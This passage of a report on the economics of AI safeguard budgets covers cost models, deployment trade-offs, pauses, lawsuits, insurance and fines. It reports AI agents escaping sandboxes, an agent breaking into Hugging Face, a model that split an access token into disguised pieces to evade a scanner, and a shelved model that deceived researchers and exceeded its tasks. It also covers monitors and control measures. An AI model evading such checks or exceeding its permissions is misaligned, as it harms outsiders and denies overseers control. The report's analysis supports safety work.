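A developer still has to find its own curve, and the evidence for doing so is weak. The Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007), where Gordon teaches, describes the model as "at least partially confirmed" by tests. Willemson sees no reason to assume that either of Gordon and Loeb's classes matches any real system. The model also assumes that the developer buys the best protection available at each price. Anthropic's move from its exchange classifier to its final cascade shows how far a developer can be from the best curve.

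Four other assumptions fit AI safeguards badly. The first is that everything happens in a single period. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) separates protective effort that wears off from structural protection that lasts, and argues that what matters is how fast attackers improve. In the worked example, if the protection lasted three years at the same yearly risk, the best up-front budget would rise from $60,000 to about $177,000, ignoring interest. If attackers got past it every four months, so that the company had to buy it three times a year, the best budget would be zero.

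The model also assumes one loss from one asset. A provider's filter usually protects many products, and judging them separately can give the wrong answer. If three products could each lose $100,000, each would fall below the $156,250 threshold, and the model would justify no spending on any of them. If one filter protected all three equally well, their combined loss of $300,000 would justify spending about $38,600. *Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) adds that the model suits independent controls, not spending that makes other controls work better. An activation probe placed in front of a classifier makes the classifier work better, so a developer should budget for the whole cascade.

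The third problem is that the model is risk-neutral. It treats a certain loss of $4,000 and a 1% chance of losing $400,000 as equally bad, but the second could close a small company. Gordon and Loeb say a risk-averse company should spend more than their formula recommends, and they exclude catastrophic losses from the model.

Finally, the Gordon–Loeb model treats protection as something a company buys once, whatever the size of its business, but the cost of many AI safeguards grows with traffic. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), the best defence budget is proportional to the amount of AI a firm deploys. The firm should spend √(λθ) − 1 units on defence for each unit of AI, where λθ combines the AI's capability with the size of the potential loss. If λθ is 1.44, for example, the firm should spend 0.2 units on defence per unit of AI.

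That answer assumes that the danger grows with traffic, which it may not. Suppose traffic doubles in the worked example, so that halving the risk costs $200,000 instead of $100,000. If the expected loss doubles too, the best budget also doubles, to $120,000. But if the danger comes from a few determined attackers and the new users are harmless, the expected loss stays at $256,000 and the best budget falls to about $26,000. If traffic doubles again in the same way, the best budget falls to zero. A developer in that position would do better with a cascade, because each new harmless user adds to the cost of checking everyone equally but not to the expected loss.

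## Limiting or delaying deployment instead of adding safeguards

In the Gordon–Loeb model, the product is given and the only choice is how much to spend on protecting it. A developer can also change the product by selling it to fewer customers, giving an agent access to fewer systems, or launching later. These choices may require little or no spending on safeguards, but the developer gives up some of the profit the product would have earned.

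### Choosing deployment and defence together

Sukwoong Choi's *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, the source of the earlier rule that defence should grow with the amount of AI a firm uses, lets the firm choose both amounts at once. In Choi's model, α is how widely the firm deploys AI and d is its spending on defence. The AI's capability is θ, the severity of a breach is λ, and μ is how ready the firm is to use AI well, for instance because it has already redesigned its workflows. All of these are in abstract units. The firm's profit is

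π = (θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d

The first term is the value of the AI, and the second is the rising cost of fitting it into more of the business. With no security risk, the firm would deploy θ + μ. The third term is the expected loss, which is the chance of a breach, α/(α + d), times the damage, λαθ. The last term is the cost of defence.

For any given deployment, another unit of defence costs 1 and reduces the expected loss by λθα²/(α + d)². Setting these equal gives α + d = α√(λθ), so

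d∗ = α(√(λθ) − 1)

This holds when λθ is above 1. Otherwise even the first unit of defence prevents less than it costs, and the firm buys none.

At that level of defence, the expected loss is α√(λθ) and the defence itself costs α√(λθ) − α. Subtracting both from the value of the AI leaves

π = (θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ))α − α²/2

Profit is highest where α equals the expression in brackets:

α∗ = θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ)

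This matches Choi's published formula, which gives positive deployment at every level of capability as long as λ is less than μ + 1.

### How a better system can justify less deployment

The table sets λ at 4 and μ at 5 and varies only the capability of the AI.

| Capability θ | Deployment with no risk | Best deployment α∗ | Defence d∗ | Chance of a breach | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 50% | 4.5 |
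| 4 | 9 | 2 | 6 | 25% | 2 |
| 9 | 14 | 3 | 15 | 17% | 4.5 |

When capability rises from 1 to 4, each unit of AI becomes worth 3 more, but the security burden (defence plus remaining losses) rises by 4 per unit, from 3 to 7, so the firm deploys less. When capability rises from 4 to 9, each unit gains 5 in value and the burden again rises by 4, so the firm deploys more. Value grows in proportion to capability, while the burden grows with the square root of capability, so deployment falls until θ equals λ and then rises. Choi calls the initial fall the deployment paradox.

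A firm with a system of capability 1 should turn down a free upgrade to capability 4, because its profit would fall from 4.5 to 2. It would gain from an upgrade only if the new system's capability was above 9.

Choi illustrates the paradox with IBM's 2024 breach costs, setting λ to 1 for the average breach of $4.88 million. With θ and μ both at 2, a healthcare firm would deploy 1.00 units and a retailer 2.62, compared with 4 for a firm that faced no risk. The order of the industries follows from their breach costs, but the point where the paradox starts depends on setting λ to 1 for an average breach, so a real hospital can't use these numbers to decide how much AI to deploy. Choi also leaves out AI that helps with defence, which could weaken the paradox, and attackers who respond to more capable systems, who could strengthen it.

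### Narrower permissions as a substitute for spending

The paradox assumes that firms give more capable systems more data, tools and authority to act, which is why damage rises with capability in Choi's formula. Choi limits the claim to firms whose access controls have fallen behind their AI, and cites surveys suggesting that many firms' controls have.

If a firm upgrades its AI but keeps the AI's access at the level a system of capability 1 would get, damage no longer grows with capability. The damage is λα instead of λαθ, and the best deployment becomes θ + μ + 1 − 2√λ. The table uses the same λ and μ as before and includes a middle case in which access grows with the square root of capability.

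| Capability θ | Best deployment if access grows with capability | If access grows with its square root | If access stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.3 | 6 |
| 9 | 3 | 8.1 | 11 |

Even the partial limit removes the paradox over this range. With fixed access, the firm also needs only 1 unit of defence per unit of AI at every capability level, instead of 3 units at capability 4 and 5 units at capability 9.

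The last two columns assume that the AI remains just as useful with less access, which is too generous. An agent that can't open the customer database can't answer some customer questions. Suppose fixed access halves the value that capability adds. At capability 9, the best deployment is then 6.5 units, still more than twice the 3 units that would be best with full access.

The Gordon–Loeb model gives the saving in dollars. The company in the earlier worked example had a 64% chance of losing $400,000, and its best budget of $60,000 brought its combined spending and expected loss to $220,000. If narrower permissions capped the loss at $150,000, the expected loss would be $96,000, which is too small to make that kind of protection worth buying. The company should therefore narrow the permissions if the engineering work and the tasks its agent can no longer do cost less than the $124,000 difference.

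Restricting an AI's permissions limits damage only if the AI can't get round the restrictions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work for long periods, that spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox so that it could post a result on the public site GitHub. Earlier models had given up. In another task, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later. A more capable model can therefore do more damage under the same permissions, so a developer has to test those restrictions again with each new model.

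### How long to wait

Waiting lowers risk only if something improves in the meantime, for example if engineers finish a safeguard or repair a flaw. A developer should wait another week if that week's work would reduce expected losses by more than the profit lost by waiting.

In this invented example, launching a product today would bring $1 million a week in profit and $6 million in expected losses from incidents. Each week of safety work before launch removes 40% of the remaining expected loss. In the last column, the developer sells to vetted customers during the wait, earning 30% of the normal profit at almost no risk.

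| Weeks of waiting | Expected loss | Expected loss plus lost profit | The same, with early sales to vetted customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6.00m | $6.00m | $6.00m |
| 1 | $3.60m | $4.60m | $4.30m |
| 2 | $2.16m | **$4.16m** | $3.56m |
| 3 | $1.30m | $4.30m | **$3.40m** |
| 4 | $0.78m | $4.78m | $3.58m |

The best delay is two weeks if the developer sells to no one in the meantime, and three weeks if it sells only to vetted customers. Those sales lower the cost of each week of delay, so the developer can wait longer for better safeguards.

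The profit lost to a delay is easy to overstate. If customers keep paying for the developer's current model, a delay costs only the extra profit the new one would have brought. Some of that extra profit may only be postponed. It is more likely to be lost for good if rivals win the customers first, or if the next model still arrives on schedule and shortens the time the delayed one is on sale.

### OpenAI's pauses

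OpenAI limited the disruption from its 2026 pauses by stopping only part of its work. After the break-in at Hugging Face, it stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could access the internet. It then reviewed the work piece by piece and restarted what it judged safe. The two-week pause it announced in August applied to reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Forlini reports that OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold after that, but smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

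The pause on some internal work with Astra delayed the model's release by at most 27 days. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company was pausing any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release on September 3. The delay was probably shorter, since OpenAI would have spent some of that time on testing anyway.

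The September pause came after an agent in a training sandbox got past the network limits and reached a public chatbot. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in Beijing Business Today (北京商报), OpenAI decided not to restart the affected run and planned a new one with more alignment work. ChatGPT and the API kept running, so the company lost no current sales, but it lost the compute spent on any work it couldn't reuse from the abandoned run.

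OpenAI has since said that pausing hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It has not said by how much.

### A shelved model and a restricted one

Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed on September 28 it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. In internal tests, the model had reportedly tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and that people expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help.

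OpenAI had already spent the money to train GPT-6.1 Astra and could not recover it by releasing the model, so that money should not have affected the decision. Shelving the model cost OpenAI the extra profit it would have earned over GPT-6 Astra, which had gone on sale weeks before. Shelving an upgrade therefore costs much less than withdrawing a company's only product. But GPT-6.1 was better at autonomous work, which is probably one of the most valuable things a new model can offer. Releasing it with narrower permissions might have kept some of that value, but this would not work well for a model that tends to exceed its permissions.

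Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to Claw Times, a news site, the company withheld the model from the public because it could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Anthropic instead gave it to selected organisations to help them secure their software (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). In June, Anthropic began selling a model of the same class to the public, with the filters described earlier.

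The restriction cost Anthropic about two months of profit from open sales, less any profit from the selected organisations. If open sales would have earned $10 million a week and the selected organisations earned it $3 million a week, the cost would be about $60 million. A developer may even have to pay for restricted use. Claw Times reports that OpenAI backed its own programme for vetted security organisations with $10 million in API credits. The credits would cost OpenAI less than $10 million if it had spare compute.

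### Delay or continuous monitoring

A pause costs more per week than monitoring, but monitoring is an ongoing cost. Suppose a lab uses $500 million of compute a year on work that needs monitoring. At the 20% overhead that OpenAI reports for its research, monitoring would cost $100 million a year. A pause would leave about $9.6 million of compute idle each week if the lab couldn't use it for anything else. Counting only compute, the lab could pause for about ten weeks a year for the same cost as monitoring.

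The answer changes if the pause also delays a new model. If that model would add $40 million a week in profit, each week of pausing costs about $50 million, and two weeks cost as much as a year of monitoring. A lab close to launching a valuable product therefore has a strong financial reason to monitor its work, if monitoring makes pauses rarer or shorter.

The evidence that safeguards prevent pauses is mixed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August its safeguards prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. But 北京商报 reports that Anthropic paused non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability after finding that its own models had escaped test environments. At the $150 an hour assumed earlier, those engineers would cost about $45 million a year, not counting the product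 work they left undone.

In September, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes of the agent's escape, and staff received it three minutes later. OpenAI still paused training and expects to "hit pause" again, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). The monitoring may have limited the harm without making a pause unnecessary. A budget should therefore include both monitoring and some weeks of lost work.

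Those weeks cost a developer less if it first releases the model to a small group. When OpenAI's long-running model began to get around its restrictions, only a limited group of employees was using it, so OpenAI could withdraw access without interrupting any customer. It turned the failures into new tests and built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action alone. When it replayed some earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only ones that OpenAI judged low in severity. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed these failures, so without the limited release, the company would have had to learn of them from paying customers.

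## Harm to outsiders and how much of it developers pay for

The Gordon–Loeb budget leaves out losses to outsiders, such as Hugging Face's costs after the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Those losses affect a developer's budget only if someone makes the developer pay for them.

### Adding outsiders' losses to the model

Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and Zhou (2015), in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*, keep the original breach function and change only the loss. L is still the company's own loss, and γ is the external loss divided by L, so an incident costs everyone together (1 + γ)L. The social optimum is the spending at which

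−S′(z, v) × (1 + γ)L = 1

and the ceiling on that spending rises from vL/e to

z∗ ≤ (1 + γ)/e × vL

Each extra dollar of outsiders' expected loss raises the ceiling by about 37 cents.

The example reuses the earlier company, which has a 64% chance of losing $400,000 and a best budget of $60,000. If an incident also costs outsiders $400,000, the social optimum is $126,274, and the company's budget is 52.5% below it. The table applies the same formula to other values of γ.

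| External loss ÷ own loss (γ) | Company's own best budget | Social optimum | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60,000 | $60,000 | 0% |
| 0.5 | $60,000 | $95,959 | 37.5% |
| 1 | $60,000 | $126,274 | 52.5% |
| 3 | $60,000 | $220,000 | 72.7% |
| 9 | $60,000 | $405,964 | 85.2% |

In the last row, the socially optimal spending on safeguards is well above $256,000, the company's expected loss with no safeguards. The company would therefore lose less money on average by buying no safeguards than by buying the socially optimal amount.

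A large shortfall in spending can still do fairly little damage. When γ is 1, raising the budget from $60,000 to $126,274 would leave the company about $19,400 worse off and save outsiders about $46,900, a net gain of $27,500. At the company's own budget, the total cost to everyone is only 8% above the minimum when γ is 1, but 82% above it when γ is 9. A government therefore has little reason to set up an expensive scheme when γ is small, but a strong reason to act when it is large.

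In the model, every dollar spent on safeguards reduces the developer's losses and outsiders' losses by the same percentage, but real safeguards differ in whom they protect. A filter that stops a chatbot from insulting people mostly saves the developer embarrassment, while one that stops it from helping someone make a pathogen mostly protects people who have never used the product. A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore tend to spend too little on safeguards overall, and too large a share of that on the first kind.

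### Why developers don't pay for all the harm

One reason is that there may be many victims, and they may be hard to identify. If a faulty shopping agent overcharges a million people by $20 each, the total harm is $20 million, but many of them won't notice the loss and hardly anyone will hire a lawyer over $20.

The cause can also be hard to trace. Suppose criminals use several chatbots to write scam messages, and 10,000 people each lose $1,000. A victim can't tell from the message which model wrote it, or whether the criminal could have written it without one. If one victim in ten can prove that a particular developer's poor safeguards were to blame, the developers pay $1 million of the $10 million in losses. A court could make up for this by awarding ten times the loss in each successful case, but it would need to know how many victims never sued.

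The third reason is that a company can't lose more than it owns, even if every victim wins in court. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but a developer worth $20 billion faces an expected loss of only $20 million. By the 37% rule, the most it would spend to protect itself is about $7.4 million, compared with about $36.8 million if it counted all the harm.

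Limited assets also affect which safeguards the developer buys.

| Safeguard | Yearly value to everyone | Yearly value to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the chance of the disaster | $50 million | $10 million |
| Halves the harm, to $50 billion | $50 million | $0 |
| Cuts the harm to $10 billion | $90 million | $10 million |

The second safeguard is worthless to the developer's owners because a $50 billion disaster would bankrupt the developer, as a $100 billion one would. Narrow permissions and fast repairs work mainly by limiting the size of the harm, so a developer with few assets has too little reason to pay for them. A single serious lawsuit may be enough to bankrupt a start-up. The largest AI developers are worth far more than $20 billion, so the cap on what they can pay affects them only in larger disasters, and no court could collect damages after a disaster that killed everyone.

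### When one company's safeguards protect another

A company may also spend too little because part of the protection it buys goes to other companies. Pym, Swierzbinski and Williams, in *The Need For Public Policy Interventions in Information Security*, model criminals who keep joining in until attacks no longer pay. If attackers on the same target share the reward, the number of attacks per target settles at

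attacks per target = average chance of a breach × reward ÷ cost of an attack

Suppose there are 100 similar companies, a breach is worth $100,000 to the attackers, an attack costs $10,000, and half the companies suffer a breach. Each company then faces five attacks. If one company cuts its chance of a breach to 30%, the average falls from 50% to 49.8%, and attacks per company fall from 5 to about 4.98. The company that paid for the improvement gets only a hundredth of this reduction, and the other 99 get the rest free. If all 100 made the same improvement, attacks would fall to three per company.

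The Conficker worm shows what can happen when the benefit of fixing a security problem goes almost entirely to others. At its peak in early 2009, it had infected between 9 and 15 million computers, which its operators could use to send spam and attack other systems. Pym and colleagues explain that it did little damage to the infected machines themselves, so many offices judged that removing it would cost more than leaving it alone. Nearly four years after its release, 1.7 million machines still had it.

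Kunreuther and Heal studied companies whose security breaches can spread to each other. Suppose two companies' AI agents exchange data. An unprotected company has a 20% chance of a $1 million breach through its own system. If it avoids that, an unprotected partner has a 25% chance of passing one on to it. A $170,000 safeguard removes only the first risk. If neither company buys it, each has an expected loss of $400,000. A company that buys it alone pays $170,000 and still expects to lose $250,000, a total of $420,000, so it is better off not buying. If both buy, each pays $170,000 and has no remaining risk. Each would therefore buy the safeguard without a subsidy if it were confident that the other would too.

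Safeguards can also increase the risk to other companies when attackers choose their targets. Pym and colleagues assume that attackers can't tell which systems are weakest. If attackers can tell, a company that improves its protection may send them to a competitor. Misuse can shift in the same way, since someone refused by one chatbot can try another. A provider's filter then prevents less harm than the provider would estimate from its own logs, and the socially optimal spending on safeguards for that provider alone is lower. The harm falls only if the person gives up or the other chatbots refuse too.

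### The sceptics' case

Harm to outsiders doesn't by itself prove that companies spend too little. The economist Eli Dourado calls that inference a "colossal error" in *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure?* (2012) and gives several reasons.

Some harm costs more to prevent than to allow. If preventing $5 of harm to one person would cost another person $10, they are better off in total if the harm occurs. In the Gordon–Loeb extension, too, some risk remains at the social optimum.

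People can also bargain over harm. Steven Cheung found that apple farmers routinely paid beekeepers for pollination, which economists had long cited as a market failure because beekeepers supposedly received nothing for it. A bank that buys access to an AI model can likewise pay for stricter filters. But the future victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack can't bargain in advance because they don't know they will be victims.

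When too many people are affected to bargain with one another, a single owner may take their interests into account. A bar owner, for example, has a reason to choose the smoking rule that customers value most, because the rule affects how much they will pay. A cloud service that hosts many AI products could similarly set rules for all of them to protect its own business. This works better for harm to customers than for harm to strangers.

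Dourado's most important argument is that a company's own losses may already justify every precaution worth taking, even if a disaster would also hurt outsiders. Suppose a $50,000 safeguard prevents $80,000 of the company's expected losses and far more of other people's. The company buys it. The next best safeguard costs $100,000 and prevents $10,000 of the company's losses and $20,000 of outsiders'. The company rejects it, and so would a regulator that counted everyone's losses, because it prevents only $30,000 of losses in total. The company therefore spends the right amount on safeguards even though the external harm is large.

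This can't happen at a positive budget on the smooth curves of the Gordon–Loeb model. The company stops where the next dollar would save it one dollar, and that dollar would also save outsiders γ dollars. The disagreement is therefore about whether useful safeguards remain just beyond the point where companies stop. Dourado found few specific precautions that firms were neglecting, and suspected that ignorance of what works was a bigger problem than poor incentives.

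AI providers can usually buy more protection. A provider can lower a classifier's threshold, send more traffic to the second stage of a cascade, or monitor work it had left unmonitored, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in. These changes cost money and may not all be worthwhile, but they come in small steps, so a smooth curve describes the options better than a single safeguard with nothing useful after it.

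The evidence that companies already spend enough on cybersecurity is also weaker than it looks. Dourado cites surveys in which executives call security a priority, and a study by Powell in which 63% of financial firms had raised their security budgets over the previous year, but a rising budget may still be too low. He also cites Soo Hoo's finding that the last dollar spent on security earned companies less than the last dollar spent on other technology. This suggests that companies spent more on security than was best for themselves, but the total return, including benefits to outsiders, could still have been high.

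### How lawsuits return the harm

The gap narrows as the developer has to pay for more of the external harm. If it pays a share r of that harm, its own loss rises from L to (1 + rγ)L. In the example with γ equal to 1, paying a quarter of the external harm raises the company's best budget from $60,000 to about $78,900, and paying half raises it to about $96,000. The incentive is the same whether the money goes to the victims or to a government, as long as an incident triggers the payment.

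Lawsuits are the most direct way to make developers pay for harm to outsiders. By November 2026, at least ten US states were suing OpenAI. Florida sued in June, and eight more states filed coordinated suits on October 14 (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). In the same week as the coordinated suits, OpenAI also faced a proposed class action over children's data and four suits from individuals who say they were harmed. Oregon sued for $2.035 billion in November (Oregon Department of Justice, *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*, 2026).

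These cases partly solve the problem of scattered victims. A state can sue over harm to thousands of people who would never sue separately, and California's courts have combined many of the private suits into one proceeding. Saved conversations show what the chatbot told the person, which makes the cause easier to trace than with most AI harms.

The cases mostly concern harm to people who used ChatGPT, especially children, but the state suits also cite the Hugging Face incident as evidence of the danger from rogue agents. Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. EconoTimes' *Oregon Attorney General Files $2 Billion ChatGPT Safety Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Oregon also claims that weak protections for minors contributed to a school shooting in British Columbia. If courts accept claims like Oregon's, developers will have to account for harm to people who never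 used their products.

Oregon is seeking $2.035 billion, but nobody yet knows what a court will award. If OpenAI had a 10% chance of losing and would then pay a tenth of the claim, its expected loss would be about $20 million. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, so a developer could reduce its legal exposure either by improving its safeguards or by promising less. They cite as evidence OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. Other developers may conclude that it's safer not to announce a safety budget.

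*Cybersecurity Investment Guidance* (Farrow and Szanton, 2016) used legal cases to roughly estimate the external losses from security failures and how much of those losses the law made companies pay for. Such estimates probably overstate the share of all AI harm that developers would pay for, because they come from cases in which the victims knew whom to sue. Few AI cases have reached a judgment, and secret settlements like Google and Character.AI's don't help other developers estimate their own L.

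Damage to its reputation can cost a developer money even when no victim can prove anything in court, because customers may leave. But they have to hear about the harm, care about it and have somewhere else to go. They will usually respond more strongly to a product that leaks their own data than to one that helps a criminal attack a stranger. Reputation therefore makes developers pay for the smallest share of the harm when the victims are furthest removed from their customers.

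### Why insurance can raise or lower the budget

Insurance moves losses from the developer to an insurer, so by itself it lowers L. Supporters hope that insurers will offset this by charging less to companies with good safeguards. For example, a hypothetical small company has $2 million in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $10 million of harm to outsiders. A safeguard that halved that chance would be worth $50,000 a year to everyone combined, in expected harm avoided.

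| Insurance | What the safeguard saves the company each year |
|---|---|
| None | $10,000 |
| $10 million of cover at a fixed premium | $0 |
| $10 million of cover at a premium that reflects the risk | $50,000 |

Insurance at a premium that reflects the risk gives the company the right incentive, because the insurer can pay for harm that the company couldn't. But the company has little reason to buy full coverage, which would cost $100,000 a year, when going without insurance costs it only $20,000 a year in expected payments before bankruptcy. A government or a large customer would have to require full coverage.

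Massacci, Swierzbinski and Williams (2017), in *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy*, doubt that insurers will solve the wider problem. In their model, companies choose how much to spend on security and whether to insure, and attackers enter if attacks are profitable. Insurance reduces total spending on security and attracts more attackers, even when premiums exactly match expected losses. Cautious companies without insurance spend extra on security to avoid a ruinous loss, and insurance gives them cheaper protection. Competing insurers also have no reason to pay for reducing attacks when most of the benefit would go to their rivals' customers. A monopoly insurer may even profit by requiring too little security, because a greater threat lets it charge more.

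That last result depends on attackers responding quickly. Massacci and colleagues also assume that everyone is fully informed, which leaves out one of the main benefits supporters expect, that insurers will teach their customers which safeguards work. An insurer that has seen hundreds of incidents might well know this better than a small deployer.

Insurers don't have much claims experience with AI risks yet. The chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh said in October that there had been "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). This makes it hard for an insurer to calculate how much a classifier or a sandbox should reduce the premium.

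Many insurers have begun to exclude AI risks instead of pricing them. A standard exclusion for general liability policies became available in January 2026. It removes cover for injuries and property damage arising from generative AI, and two narrower versions remove only part of that cover. Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that by April, five large insurers, including Chubb, Travelers and AIG, had filed to use these forms or their own equivalents. A review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-year.

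Those records don't show how many businesses have lost cover. A lawyer interviewed in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) expected the number to become clear only as policies came up for renewal. Most insurers' policies still don't mention AI, which leaves claims open to dispute, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). A business that loses cover may struggle to replace it. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) found no substitute among policies sold by state-licensed insurers.

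The effect of an insurance exclusion on safeguards depends on the company's assets. A deployer with $100 million in assets that loses its cover for a $10 million harm now bears all of it, so its L rises and it should spend more on safeguards. A deployer with $2 million in assets bears only a fifth of the harm, and its victims may go unpaid. Its L still rises if its old premium was fixed, but if the premium reflected its safeguards, the exclusion reduces its incentive to maintain them.

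### How much the fines add

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers of the most advanced models to register, publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives the maximum fine as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that the law is meant to address "catastrophic risk", which starts at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The higher fine is less than 0.3% of that property damage. It is also under 0.6% of yearly revenue for any company that counts as a large developer, since the law's revenue threshold is $500 million.

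A developer can also avoid the fine without preventing any harm. If it registers, publishes its framework and follows the reporting rules, New York cannot fine it under those duties even if a disaster follows. The fine mainly makes hiding an incident more expensive. New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The unit makes a fine more likely but does not increase its size.

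The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so none of them would add much to L directly. Incident reports could raise L indirectly by helping victims find out who harmed them, but New York has limited this benefit by exempting the reports from its public records law.

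California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. Legislators dropped liability provisions before passing it (Winshell, 2025, *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*). Those provisions could have raised L far more than the fine does. The law didn't cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, has since asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

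The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This may become the first test of the California fine. If the allegation is right, the maximum fine for one violation would still be far less than the value of the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

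The European Union's fines are large enough to affect a developer's budget. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, so weak safeguards can themselves be a violation. But the maximum fine depends on revenue, so a company that has spent heavily on a powerful model and sold little could cause great harm and face a small fine.

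### Comparing the instruments

A hypothetical developer with $20 billion in revenue has a 5% chance each year of an incident that would cost it $200 million directly and cost outsiders $1 billion.

| Source of payment | Assumption | Added to the developer's L |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Victims with 30% of the harm can prove it and settle for half | $150 million |
| Lost customers | 0.5% of a year's revenue, at a 40% profit margin | $40 million |
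| EU fine | A 50% chance of paying a tenth of the maximum | $30 million |
| New York fine | The maximum for a first violation | $1 million |
| **Total** | | **$221 million** |

The developer pays for 22% of the external harm. If halving the risk costs $5 million on the Class I curve with β = 1, these payments raise its best safeguard budget from $2.1 million to $5.3 million. The social optimum is $12.3 million, so the payments close a little under a third of the gap.

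Most of the developer's incentive to prevent harm to outsiders comes from lawsuits. If twice as many victims could prove their case, the best safeguard budget would rise to about $7 million, while tripling the New York fine would add only about $24,000. Insurance could remove much of this incentive. If an insurer covered the lawsuits at a premium that didn't depend on the developer's safeguards, the best budget would fall to $3.2 million.

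## A safeguard budget worked through

A hypothetical company sells an AI agent that manages customers' accounts and spends $10 million a year on inference. A serious incident would cost the company $10 million and cost other people $30 million that they couldn't recover. With no safeguard beyond the model's own training, the chance of an incident is 40% a year. The company can add an activation probe, a cascade, or a reasoning monitor that reads all traffic.

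| Option | Compute | Refusals and delay | Yearly chance of an incident | Developer's total | Everyone's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 | 40% | $4.0m | $16.0m |
| Probe | $0.2m | $0.1m | 20% | $2.3m | $8.3m |
| Cascade | $0.5m | $0.15m | 10% | **$1.65m** | $4.65m |
| Reasoning monitor | $2.0m | $0.3m | 4% | $2.7m | **$3.9m** |

Each total is the cost of the safeguard plus the expected loss, using a loss of $10 million for the developer and $40 million for everyone, including the developer. The developer picks the cascade, but the monitor is better for society. The monitor costs $1.65 million more than the cascade and prevents an additional $2.4 million of expected losses, of which only $0.6 million would fall on the developer.

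The costs are invented but plausible. The monitor's 20% overhead matches OpenAI's figure for its research monitoring, and the cascade's overhead is a quarter of that. *StepShield* (2026) found almost the same ratio in a test on AI agents. Simple rules settled 74.2% of the agents' steps at no cost, so a model had to judge only the remaining quarter.

The chances of an incident are harder to justify. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, estimates the share of incidents prevented by multiplying the shares of failures detected, caught in time and contained. To cut the risk from 40% to 4%, the monitor and the staff behind it would have to achieve about 96.5% on each of the three. The cascade needs only about 91% on each.

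Ranking the options by return per dollar would be a mistake. The probe prevents $6.70 of losses per dollar spent and the cascade $4.60, yet the developer is $650,000 better off with the cascade. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to judging spending proposals, also tells officials not to use a fixed ratio of benefits to costs as the threshold for approval.

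The developer would spend $0.65 million and society would spend $2.3 million. Both amounts are below the Gordon–Loeb ceiling of 37% of expected loss, which is $1.47 million for the developer and $5.89 million for society.

### The break-even points

Each step is worth its extra cost if an incident would cause a loss greater than that cost divided by the amount by which the step lowers the chance of an incident.

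| Step | Extra cost | Fall in yearly chance | Pays if an incident costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing to probe | $0.3m | 20 points | $1.5m |
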